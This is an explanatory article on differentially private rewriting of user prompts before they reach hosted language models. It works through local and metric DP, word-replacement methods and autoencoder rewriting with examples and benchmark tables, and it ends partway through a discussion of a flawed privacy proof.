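# What hosted language models learn from prompts, and rewriting text with differential privacy before it is sent

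## What a hosted model receives, and what differential privacy promises

A hosted language model runs on a provider's servers, and people use it over the internet through a chat page, an app or another program. They send their text to the provider, whose machines normally process it as readable plaintext. Differentially private rewriting (DP rewriting) is one attempt to keep the original text from the provider. Software on the sender's side randomly rewrites the text before it is sent, and a mathematical bound limits how much the new text can reveal about the original. Researchers have built such procedures for text since 2018, some years before public chat services gave most people a reason to want them.

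Suppose a tenant types this into a hosted chat model:

> My name is Nadia Brandt. I am 34 and earn 80,000 a year. My doctor has just prescribed an antidepressant and I am behind on my rent. Please write to my landlord and ask for two more weeks to pay.

The letter needs her name and the two weeks but not her age or salary, and she can decide whether to tell the landlord about the prescription. The provider receives all of this either way, with her health condition and debt linked to her name.

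### What reaches the server

Brandt's browser encrypts the prompt before sending it, which stops whoever runs the café Wi-Fi from reading it. The provider can still read it, because its server holds the key and decrypts the message. In the ordinary set-up, the server needs the decrypted text to run the model on it.

Software on the server then cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Each token has a number in a fixed list, so anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into the text. Next, the model swaps each number for an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token (other embeddings represent a sentence or a whole text). If Brandt's device did this step itself and sent only the vectors, they would still carry a good deal of the text. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher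 and Matthes, 2022) cites work on medical records in which nearly 70% of the personally identifiable information could be reconstructed from embeddings.

Brandt's message is a hard prompt, one made of ordinary words. Hard prompts can be much longer. For example, a housing charity that runs a letter-writing service might put instructions and a few worked examples, perhaps real letters from earlier clients, before every request. The charity could also use a soft prompt, a short list of number vectors that it trains on such letters and places before the input in place of words. People can't read a soft prompt, but its numbers depend on the training letters, so it may also reveal something about them.

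Most work in this field assumes that the adversary is an honest-but-curious server, which performs the task asked of it but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, name the remote model as the adversary. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, distrust both the model and the channel to it. They trust the user's device and any infrastructure that a trusted party, such as an employer or a bank, puts between the device and the model.

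Employees and contractors who review conversations may also see the text, as may the cloud company that rents machines to the provider, an intruder, or a court, depending on what the provider keeps. Senders often do not think about this when typing. Batan Arachchige and colleagues mention the Samsung employees who entered confidential meeting records and details of unreleased products into a language model.

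According to *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), virtually all the algorithms it covers keep their guarantee against adversaries with unlimited computing power. So a malicious server learns no more from a given DP-rewritten text than an honest-but-curious one could. A malicious server can, however, return a bad letter or ask follow-up questions that lead Brandt to send more. Rewriting also does not hide the account, payment details and network address that arrive with the text.

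### Local differential privacy

Differential privacy began with a trusted server that holds many people's records and adds noise to its answers to questions about them. This is the setting of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of a 2006 paper. Any answer must be nearly as likely whether or not one particular person's record is in the database. This doesn't help Brandt, because she would rather not trust the server.

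Local DP moves the randomness to the sender, so that nobody else handles the original. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) treats each person as the holder of a database with one record. Any two such databases differ in just one record, so any two inputs count as neighbours, and the bound has to cover every pair. For a procedure $M$ this gives the condition

$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]\qquad\text{for all inputs }x,x'\text{ and all outputs }y.$$

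The symbols mean the following:

- $M$ is the random procedure on the sender's device. Run twice on the same text, it may give two different results.
- $x$ and $x'$ are any two inputs the sender might have had. If the unit of protection is the whole text, $x$ could be Brandt's prompt and $x'$ a request for a lasagne recipe.
- $y$ is one particular output, the thing the server sees.
- $\Pr$ is a probability over the random draws inside $M$ and nothing else. It does not depend on what anyone believes about Brandt.
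- $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, a number that is zero or more, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... A small $\varepsilon$ forces the two probabilities close together.

Since the bound also holds with $x$ and $x'$ swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) explains that the output must be independent of the input at $\varepsilon = 0$ and can be the input itself at $\varepsilon = \infty$.

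The lasagne example shows how strict this condition is for whole texts. If $\varepsilon = 1$, whatever text $M$ sends out for Brandt's prompt, it must also send out for the lasagne request at least 37% as often. A procedure that obeys this cannot reliably convey to the model that she wants a letter, let alone to whom. One can protect a smaller unit instead, such as a single word or character, but then the rest of the sentence can still reveal it. Ganesh and colleagues regard this as a structural problem because language has no universal unit of sensitive information, so protecting a whole conversation needs a prohibitive amount of noise, and protecting single words rarely hides what is private. Much of the work on DP rewriting can be read as a search for a tolerable compromise between these two, using a larger $\varepsilon$, a smaller unit or a looser definition.

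### The budget as odds

An $\varepsilon$ of 3 means little by itself. It becomes easier to judge as a limit on guessing. Suppose an observer has narrowed one word of the prompt down to two possibilities, $x$ = "antidepressant" and $x'$ = "antibiotic", and then sees the output $y$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds the observer started with by the ratio that DP bounds:

$$\frac{\Pr[x\mid y]}{\Pr[x'\mid y]}=\frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[x]}{\Pr[x']}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr[x]}{\Pr[x']}.$$

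From an even guess the starting odds are 1, so the observer's certainty can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. That is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$, 95% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and over 99.99% at $\varepsilon = 10$. Here are the same ceilings for observers who began with a weaker suspicion:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Ceiling from a 50% guess | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
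| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection. Someone who thought the antidepressant a one-in-a-hundred possibility may end up almost certain of it. Pathiraja and Reiter note in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (2026) that the literature recommends values below 1, although people use larger ones in practice. They propose that a data holder first decide how large an increase in an adversary's odds is tolerable, then calculate $\varepsilon$ from that. If Brandt would accept at most a doubling of the odds between any two inputs, the inequality above gives $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, about 0.7.

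These numbers are upper limits, and an observer often learns less. They cover only what the observer learns beyond what they already knew. If the provider already has Brandt's pharmacy records, DP does not protect the information in them. Klymenko and colleagues describe the protection as plausible deniability, meaning that an attacker may still extract a keyword from a protected text but cannot be sure the author wrote that word.

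### Three ways to add the randomness

Differential privacy is a property that many different procedures can have. Most of the methods for text are based on three general-purpose ones.

The oldest is randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Ted explains it in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* with a question about illegal drugs. Each participant flips a coin in secret. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the procedure satisfies local DP with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a participant uses drugs, a "yes" raises that estimate to 75%.

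With more than two possible answers, the procedure keeps the true one with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(k-1+e^{\varepsilon})$, where $k$ is the number of possibilities, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Batan Arachchige and colleagues apply this to every character of a prompt, with $k = 94$ printable characters. At $\varepsilon = 3$, each character is kept only 18% of the time. This is lower than the 95% in the table because the 95% is for an observer who has only two candidates left, while the 18% is for one who finds all 94 equally likely. Real text gives many clues about which letters and words can come next, so readers of prompts are usually closer to the first observer than the second.

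The Laplace mechanism adds a random amount $\eta$ to a number. The probability density of $\eta$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|\eta|/\Delta}$, where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that the true value can change between neighbouring inputs. The typical size of the noise is $\Delta/\varepsilon$. For a count of people with some yes-or-no attribute, adding or removing one person changes the result by at most 1, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the count is off by about 1 on average, which is negligible in a database of thousands. The noise is much larger for a single salary such as Brandt's. If salaries can lie anywhere from 0 to 200,000, then under local DP any salary is a neighbour of any other, so $\Delta$ is 200,000 and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the average size of the noise is also 200,000. Her salary of 80,000 might be sent as 43,000, 310,000 or a negative number. To reduce the average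 error to 20,000, she would need $\varepsilon = 10$. Text methods can add noise in the same way to embeddings, because embeddings are lists of numbers.

The exponential mechanism, which Klymenko and colleagues credit to McSherry and Talwar (2007), chooses among things that are not numbers. It gives every candidate $r$ a score $u(x,r)$ based on how well it suits the input $x$, then picks $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon u(x,r)/2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the most that any score can change when the input changes. The exponent is divided by 2 because changing the input alters both the chosen candidate's weight and the total weight of all candidates, and each change can account for up to half of $\varepsilon$.

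Suppose the word is "antidepressant" and the candidates are "antidepressant" itself (score 1), "painkiller" (0.6) and "umbrella" (0), with $\Delta = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the weights are 4.48, 2.46 and 1, so the original word stays 56% of the time, "painkiller" replaces it 31% of the time and "umbrella" 13% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the original stays 88% of the time. Adding 10,000 more words with a score of 0 to the list lowers the chance of keeping "antidepressant" at $\varepsilon = 3$ from 56% to under 0.05%, because each added word has a weight of 1 and together they total 10,000.

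### Composition and post-processing

Each of these mechanisms protects one answer, one number or one word, but a prompt has many words. When several DP steps run on the same text, their budgets add up, by a rule called composition. If each step uses fresh randomness, the probability of seeing all the outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Between two inputs, each probability can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is that step's budget, so the product can differ by a factor of at most $e$ raised to the sum of the budgets.

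So 20 words at $\varepsilon = 3$ each give a total of 60. In Brandt's prompt, that covers the text up to and including "antidepressant", and all 40 words give 120. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, call the composed guarantee unified but weaker. At $\varepsilon = 60$, the bound is a factor of $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$, which is too large to exclude anything in practice.

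This bound is a worst case. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) works through an example with two noisy yes-or-no answers. Together they can shift the odds by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, but the two random draws may also cancel out. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the full shift towards the truth happens 53% of the time, no shift 39% of the time, and a full shift towards the wrong answer 7% of the time. A text with a budget of 60 may therefore be better protected than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be measured.

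The addition also means that a quoted $\varepsilon$ is useless without its unit. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) compares rewriting systems, some of which state their budget per sentence and others per token. A budget of $\varepsilon$ per token adds up to $n\varepsilon$ for a sentence of $n$ tokens. Budgets also add up across messages, so if Brandt dislikes the first letter and sends a freshly randomized version of the same prompt, the second version's $\varepsilon$ is added to the first's.

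Meisenbacher and colleagues point out that replacing words one for one gives an output with as many words as the original. The output therefore reveals the prompt's length, a further leak that the sum does not include. A ten-word prompt can never produce a forty-word output, so the ratio in the definition is infinite when that prompt is compared with a forty-word one, and the composed guarantee holds only among texts of equal length.

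Under the post-processing rule, later computation on a DP output does not weaken the guarantee, provided the computation has no other access to the original. The server can correct the spelling of a scrambled prompt, guess the missing words and write the letter, and the bound still holds. Batan Arachchige and colleagues base their whole method on this rule, leaving the remote model to repair the scrambled text. But the condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose Brandt's device compares each rewritten prompt with the original and generates another until the meaning is close enough. The choice of which version to send now depends on the original, so the stated $\varepsilon$ no longer describes what the server sees. Putting her real name back into the finished letter is harmless as long as the letter stays on her device.

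### Metric differential privacy

Local DP makes no distinction between pairs of inputs. "Antidepressant" must be as hard to tell from "umbrella" as from "painkiller", and this is what makes the noise so destructive. Metric DP relaxes it by putting a distance $d(x,x')$ into the exponent:

$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

An observer will have difficulty telling nearby inputs apart but may be able to distinguish distant ones. The idea became popular early on for location data, where $d$ is distance on the map, so a phone can reveal its city while obscuring its street. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) notes that the metric should fit the application and the kind of privacy wanted. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) then extended the idea to people who obfuscate their own data before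 sending it. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) describes the trade-off as protecting precise values while disclosing coarser information.

For Brandt's salary, let one unit of distance be 10,000 and let $\varepsilon = 1$. Laplace noise with an average size of 10,000 is now enough, instead of 200,000. The distance between 80,000 and 85,000 is 0.5, so an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can become at most 62% confident in either. Between 80,000 and 20,000 the distance is 6, and the maximum is 99.8%. The provider cannot determine her exact salary but can learn roughly which bracket she is in.

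For words, $d$ is usually the distance between their embeddings, so the guarantee at a given $\varepsilon$ depends on the embeddings used. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) states that the bound on any two points is $\varepsilon$ times their distance. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the 95% ceiling holds only for two words exactly one unit apart. For words at distance 4, the ceiling is above 99.999%. Doubling every number in the embedding table doubles all the distances, which doubles the bound and weakens the guarantee at the same $\varepsilon$. Values of $\varepsilon$ from papers that use different embeddings are therefore not directly comparable.

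Closeness in an embedding also may not match what a person wants to hide. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a question about a medication, in which DP replaces the drug's name with that of a similar drug. The provider cannot be confident which drug the user takes, but it still learns a good deal about the likely illness. Brandt probably minds less about revealing the name of her pill than about the landlord or the provider knowing that she is depressed, and the swap does little to hide that.

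Ordinary DP is a special case of metric DP in which $d$ is the number of records that differ between two databases. For texts, $d$ can be the number of positions where the words differ. If each word gets independent noise at a budget of 3, two texts that differ in one word produce any given output with probabilities at most a factor of $e^3$ apart, because the factors for the shared words cancel out. The budget of 60 applies only to two texts that differ at every position. For an observer who knows everything in the prompt except the name of the medicine, the bound is $e^3$.

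### From publishing text to sending prompts

DP rewriting is any randomized procedure that takes in a text and outputs another text while satisfying DP. The similarly named DP-Rewrite is open-source software for building and testing such procedures. Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal presented it in *DP-Rewrite* (2022) and used it to find a privacy leak in an earlier system. In their example of DP rewriting, a text from a traveller who wants to fly from Newark to Cleveland on Friday becomes one about flights from Los Angeles to Houston this week.

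That result is good enough for releasing text to others, which was the main purpose of most early methods. Klymenko and colleagues list hospital records and doctors' notes, online reviews, social media posts and government records as the typical material. A researcher can use ten thousand rewritten flight requests to train a program to recognize such requests, even if the cities are wrong. The noise matters even less for statistics. In Ted's drug survey, suppose 400 out of 1,000 people answer yes. About half of all the answers are random, or roughly 250 yeses and 250 noes. Subtracting those leaves 150 yeses out of 500, or 30%. Nobody knows who takes drugs, but the total is still about right because the noise cancels over many people.

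Hosted chat models gave the same methods a second use. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes how researchers now apply local DP to a user's prompt before it goes to a cloud model, first by adding noise to each token's embedding and later by using shorter lists of replacement words and paraphrasing. The mathematics is the same, but the noise no longer averages out over many people. Brandt sends one prompt and needs one letter, asking her own landlord for two weeks, so a well-written letter that asks for three months is a failure. Ganesh and colleagues looked at 11 publicly available tools for prompt privacy and found none that used differential privacy, although a large part of the research literature does. They attribute this to accessibility, since people adopt tools they can understand. The example of the traveller who wanted to get to Cleveland suggests a simpler reason, which is that the noise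 can change what the user is asking for.

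## Replacing words one at a time, 2018 to 2022

Some of the earliest work on differential privacy for text aimed to hide who had written a document. Fernandes, Dras and McIver (2018), in *Author Obfuscation using Generalised Differential Privacy*, proposed metric DP for this because it needs only a distance between documents, not a database of many people. Their next paper, *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (2018), treats a document as an unordered collection of words, called a bag of words, and randomly replaces each one. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2018), in *SynTF*, also replaced words at random but released only a count of each. Word counts are enough for a program that sorts documents by topic, but not for answering Brandt's request.

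### Noise on a word's embedding

*Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) keeps the words in order, so the output is still a text. For each word, the method looks up the embedding, adds a new random vector to it, and outputs the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest to the result. The probability density of the noise vector $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|z\|}$, where $\|z\|$ is its length. To draw $z$, the software picks a direction at random and then a length from a gamma distribution with mean $n/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions.

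In this example, the vectors are invented and have only two dimensions, so with $\varepsilon = 2$ the noise has an average length of 1. If the software draws the noise (0.9, −0.5) for "antidepressant" in Brandt's prompt, the word moves from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.9, 0.5).

| Word | Invented vector | Distance from "antidepressant" | Distance from the noisy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| antidepressant | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 | 1.03 |
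| antibiotic | (3.0, 0.2) | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| painkiller | (2.6, 1.8) | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| umbrella | (−4.0, 3.0) | 6.32 | 7.34 |

The nearest word is now "antibiotic", so the provider reads that word. If the noise had been (−0.3, 0.2), the nearest word would still have been "antidepressant", and it would have been sent unchanged.

The privacy proof relies on the triangle inequality. The distances from any point in the space to two words $w$ and $w'$ differ by at most $d(w,w')$, so the probability densities of the noise landing there from each word differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d(w,w')}$. The same bound holds for the probability of landing in the region of points nearest to a given output word. In the example, seeing "antibiotic" can shift an observer's odds between "antidepressant" and "antibiotic" by a factor of at most 13, and between "antidepressant" and "umbrella" by a factor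 of at most about 310,000.

Real embeddings have far more dimensions. With 300 of them and $\varepsilon = 10$, the average noise vector has length 30. Most of that length points away from any other word, so the original word can still be left unchanged. But the noise grows with the dimension while the formal bound stays the same. Partly for this reason, Feyisetan and colleagues tested values of ε up to 52, which would be meaningless in ordinary local DP.

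They recommend choosing ε by running the method many times on each word and recording how often the word comes back unchanged and how many different words appear. At $\varepsilon = 5$ with 50-dimensional embeddings, every word produced at least 300 different outputs in 1,000 runs, and none came back unchanged more than 500 times. These counts are more informative than the value of ε alone, although they describe words in isolation.

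In their tests, models trained on noisy text to tell positive film reviews from negative ones lost less than 2% in accuracy. Question answering lost the most accuracy. They also ran a membership inference test on search queries, in which a score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. The attack scored 1.0 on the raw queries, 0.36 at $\varepsilon = 23$ and 0.98 at $\varepsilon = 52$, so the noise stopped this attack over only part of the range of $\varepsilon$.

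### Drawing the replacement from a list

*Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) drops the noise vector. Its method, SanText, uses the exponential mechanism to replace each word $x$ with a word $y$ from the whole vocabulary, which can be $x$ itself, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon d(x,y)/2}$. If the four invented words above were the whole vocabulary, then at $\varepsilon = 2$ "antidepressant" would stay 61% of the time and become "painkiller" 22% of the time, "antibiotic" 17% and "umbrella" 0.1%.

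The software can compute these probabilities once and store them, so SanText took about 2 minutes on a set of film reviews that took the earlier method 117 minutes. A classifier trained on SanText's output judged the sentiment of reviews correctly 51%, 58% and 84% of the time at $\varepsilon$ = 1, 2 and 3, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the output of calibrated multivariate perturbations gave 51%, 51% and 53% at the same values of $\varepsilon$, and training on the original text gave 93%.

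A real vocabulary has many thousands of useless replacements for a word, and their small probabilities add up. *SynTF* includes the general result that if only a few outputs are any good, ε must grow with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. With the scores used earlier (1 for the original word, 0 for each of 10,000 useless ones), ε must be about 18 for the mechanism to keep the original half of the time. One can avoid this by leaving some words unchanged or shortening the list of possible replacements.

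SanText+, from the same paper as SanText, leaves some common words unchanged. It ranks the vocabulary by frequency and treats the rarest 90% of words as sensitive. It passes every sensitive word through the exponential mechanism, which chooses only among sensitive words. A common word stays the same with probability $1-p$ and otherwise becomes a sensitive word. Yue and colleagues used $p = 0.3$, so common words stayed the same 70% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 1$, SanText turned "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" into "heated collide. charming activity cause challenges beneath tends", while SanText+ gave "it unclear a charming and often hounds journey". SanText+ raised accuracy from 51% to 78% at $\varepsilon = 1$, but only from 84% to 85% at $\varepsilon = 3$.

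The drawback is that common words lose their protection. No other word can turn into a common word, so any common word the server receives must have been in the same place in the original. For sensitive outputs, the exponent in the bound increases from $\varepsilon d$ to $\varepsilon d + \ln(1/p)$, an extra 1.2 at $p = 0.3$. Frequency is also a crude test of what is sensitive. "I am behind on my rent" may consist entirely of common words, and about four of the six would then survive on average. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in what they consider sensitive, and leave better tests to future work.

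CusText, introduced in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022), shortens the list instead by dividing the vocabulary into fixed groups, usually of 20 words. The algorithm picks any ungrouped word, groups it with its 19 nearest neighbours among the words still available, and repeats this until every word has a group. The exponential mechanism then chooses a replacement from the word's own group, with scores scaled so that the sensitivity is 1. At $\varepsilon = 3$, a word in a group of 20 stays unchanged between 5% and 19% of the time, depending on how close the other words are. A variant, CusText+, leaves stopwords such as "the" and "my" unchanged.

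The guarantee here is ordinary ε-DP, but only between words in the same group. Words from different groups can never produce the same output, so the output always reveals the group to the server. If the group containing "antidepressant" consisted of psychiatric medicines, Brandt's kind of illness would be visible even at $\varepsilon = 0$. CusText's accuracy on the film reviews hardly depended on ε (70%, 72% and 70% at $\varepsilon$ = 1, 2 and 3), probably because the group carries much of the useful information and the privacy budget does not cover the choice of group.

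To compare CusText with SanText, Chen and colleagues converted metric-DP budgets, which apply per unit of distance, to an overall ε by multiplying them by the largest distance between two words in the vocabulary. At an overall ε of 3, SanText's accuracy was 51%, compared with the 84% that Yue and colleagues had reported for a budget of 3 per unit of distance. Chen and colleagues describe the converted privacy levels as similar, but SanText's bound then covers any two words in the vocabulary, while CusText's covers only words in the same group of 20, so some of CusText's advantage comes from a weaker guarantee.

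Both methods also depend on which words the vocabulary contains. Chen and colleagues left words outside their 65,713-word list unchanged, except for numbers. A rare surname could therefore stay in the prompt, even though it may be the most identifying word there.

### Words with few neighbours

Embeddings are unevenly spaced. If a word has no close neighbours, the noisy point is often still nearest to the word itself, even when the noise is large. Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, point out that this can leave sensitive words unchanged. They stretch the noise distribution from a sphere into an ellipsoid, longest in the direction in which the embeddings vary most, while keeping its overall scale the same. This makes isolated words more likely to be replaced by a neighbour. The bound still holds,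 but with a distance that is stretched in the same way. The method uses the same ellipsoid for the whole vocabulary, so the shape cannot suit every isolated word.

*TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) instead chooses among words, as SanText does. Its truncated exponential mechanism scores each word within a set distance of the original by its closeness to the original. A single stand-in represents all the words further away, and if the mechanism selects the stand-in, it picks one of those words at random. A word with many close neighbours is therefore likely to become one of them, while an isolated word may become an unrelated one. On film reviews at $\varepsilon = 2$, a classifier reached 75% accuracy with TEM and 52% with calibrated multivariate perturbations, and a membership inference attack did no better than guessing against either. Carvalho and colleagues concede that TEM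 gives no significant formal privacy from $\varepsilon = 4$ upwards. The older method still gave some protection against the attack at these budgets, because it adds more noise than its guarantee requires.

### A common test

Each of these papers used its own datasets, budgets and measures. In *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy*, Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on the same two tasks, judging the sentiment of 12,000 film reviews and sorting 24,000 news excerpts into four topics. They used $\varepsilon$ = 1, 5 and 10 and embeddings with 50, 100 and 300 dimensions. For each combination, they trained a small neural network on the rewritten text and tested it on text rewritten in the same way. The seven methods did not include CusText, but they did include two not yet mentioned here: the truncated Gumbel mechanism, which picks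 from a short list of nearby words, and the Vickrey mechanism, which chooses between the two nearest neighbours of a noisy point.

These are the results for film reviews with 300 dimensions, where the network scored 84.5% on the original text:

| Method | Accuracy at ε = 1 / 5 / 10 | Words changed at ε = 1 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SynTF | 76% / 76% / 76% | 70% / 75% / 78% |
| Calibrated multivariate perturbations | 51% / 57% / 75% | 98% / 97% / 79% |
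| Mahalanobis | 52% / 54% / 68% | 98% / 98% / 89% |
| SanText | 71% / 69% / 69% | 67% / 59% / 59% |
| Truncated Gumbel | 82% / 81% / 81% | 70% / 70% / 71% |
| Vickrey | 54% / 59% / 69% | 98% / 98% / 93% |
| TEM | 50% / 82% / 83% | 98% / 1% / 0.1% |

TEM's accuracy jumps between $\varepsilon = 1$ and 5 because it almost stops changing the text. In the benchmark's printed sample, TEM returns the review word for word at $\varepsilon = 5$. Truncated Gumbel looks like the best compromise, but it turned a given word into only about 13 different words in 100 runs, which makes the original easier to guess. SanText's accuracy hardly changes with $\varepsilon$, which is odd because Yue and colleagues found a strong dependence. The two implementations may differ, so I would not rank SanText on this table.

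On the news task, at $\varepsilon = 1$ with 300 dimensions, calibrated multivariate perturbations changed 99% of the words, yet the network still found the right topic 51% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. That is useful to someone who sorts news, but the topic is part of what Brandt wants to hide. She would not get her letter either. Even at $\varepsilon = 5$, the method's version of a review begins "relay neighborhood crime dubai hiroshima vampyre".

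### The objections of 2022 and the reply

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, two of whom had written *SynTF*, criticized the whole approach in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. Their first objection is that the output has a fixed length, which limits the guarantee as described earlier. The method also cannot shorten, split or reorder a sentence. Long sentences full of subordinate clauses stay that way even after every word has changed, and earlier studies had identified authors from syntax alone.

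The software introduces grammatical errors because it replaces each word independently of the others. Mattern and colleagues ran calibrated multivariate perturbations on 1,000 words and counted how often the part of speech changed, for instance from noun to adjective. It changed for 17.3% of words at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 7.8% at $\varepsilon = 10$. In Brandt's 40-word prompt, that would be about seven and three words, respectively.

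Their remaining theoretical objection is that the budget grows with every word. Metric DP makes this easy to miss because the distance $d$ between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words, so $d$ grows while the quoted ε stays the same. They compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", then add "and will get a coffee" to both. The difference in style is the same in both pairs, but the longer texts are likely to be further apart, so the bound allows an observer to tell them apart more easily. The paraphrasing model that they propose instead of word replacement also has a budget that grows with length.

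They also tested whether the noise hides who wrote a text, using film reviews by ten people. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An author classifier trained on ordinary reviews scored 0.98 on the originals and 0.28 after calibrated multivariate perturbations at $\varepsilon = 10$. But an attacker who knows the method can produce noisy training text too, and a classifier trained that way scored 0.90. A sentiment classifier also trained on noisy text fell from 0.71 to 0.52, so the noise harmed sentiment classification more than author identification. At $\varepsilon = 6$, the author score dropped to 0.58 and the sentiment score to 0.22.

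Defenders reply that metric DP was never meant to hide all words equally. Feyisetan and colleagues had already argued this in 2019. They chose the looser definition because ordinary local DP would leave almost no probability of picking a related word from a large vocabulary, and they make "no claim" to the guarantees of classical DP. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the method protects "antidepressant" better against "painkiller" than against "umbrella".

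The method reveals the neighbourhood of each word by design, and its ε has to be reinterpreted for each embedding. Feyisetan and colleagues also intended it for a narrower use, in which a trusted curator collects one word from each user, such as a survey answer, and passes a noisy version to an analyst. Brandt would be sending 40 related words to a reader she does not trust, and the words around a replaced word can reveal the original. Meisenbacher and colleagues call this weakness contextual vulnerability, and later attacks on SanText and CusText exploited it.

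## Rewriting from a noisy sentence vector, 2021 to 2023

Replacing words one at a time preserves a sentence's length and structure, and the privacy budget grows with every word. From 2021, researchers tried to avoid both problems with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into text. If software adds noise to the numbers, the decoder writes a new sentence from the distorted list. When the list has a fixed length, a single privacy budget can cover the whole sentence, however many words it has.

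### ADePT

Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy (2021), in *ADePT*, built such a system at Amazon Alexa. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a vector $r$ of $n$ numbers. The software then clips the vector, which means that it shrinks any vector longer than a fixed length $C$ to exactly that length, and adds random noise $\eta$ to every number:

$$r'=r\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|r\|_2}\right)+\eta .$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without clipping, the vectors of two sentences could be any distance apart, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the difference. The decoder then writes a sentence one word at a time, using $r'$ and the words it has already written. Because the decoder receives only the noisy vector, it should count as post-processing, so a privacy proof only has to cover the clipping and the noise.

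In one example from the ADePT paper, the system rewrote a request for flights "on january first 1992 from boston to san francisco" as "what are the flights on thursday going from dallas to san francisco". A word-replacement method turned the same request into one for flights "on february inhales 1923 from boston to san mostrar". ADePT's sentence is much more fluent, but it asks for a different flight. At other times its decoder repeated words, as in "show all flights flights flights boston to any time".

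Krishna and colleagues wanted to train classifiers to recognize the intent of a request, such as buying a ticket. Rewriting can change a request's intent, so they put the intent label at the front of each sentence and had the autoencoder rewrite the two together. They trained classifiers on the rewritten sentences and ran a membership inference attack on those classifiers. ADePT generally made the classifiers more accurate and the attack less successful than word replacement did. But the attack tested only whether a classifier revealed its training sentences, not whether someone who reads a rewritten sentence can work out the original, which is what Brandt would want to know.

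### The error in the proof

According to the proof, adding Laplace noise with a scale of $2C/\varepsilon$ to each number gives ε-DP, because two points in a ball of radius $C$ are at most $2C$ apart. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) showed that the proof uses the wrong kind of distance.

Let $v$ and $v'$ be the clipped vectors of two sentences, and let $b$ be the scale of the noise. The noise on each number is independent, so the probability density of a noisy vector $z$ is a product of $n$ terms, and the ratio of the two densities is

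$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-|z_i-v_i|/b}}{e^{-|z_i-v'_i|/b}}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|v_i-v'_i|\right).$$

The exponent contains the sum of the absolute differences. To keep the ratio from exceeding $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every pair of sentences, $b$ must be at least the largest possible sum divided by $\varepsilon$. ADePT's clipping limits the Euclidean length of the sentence vector, but the sum can be much larger than that limit.

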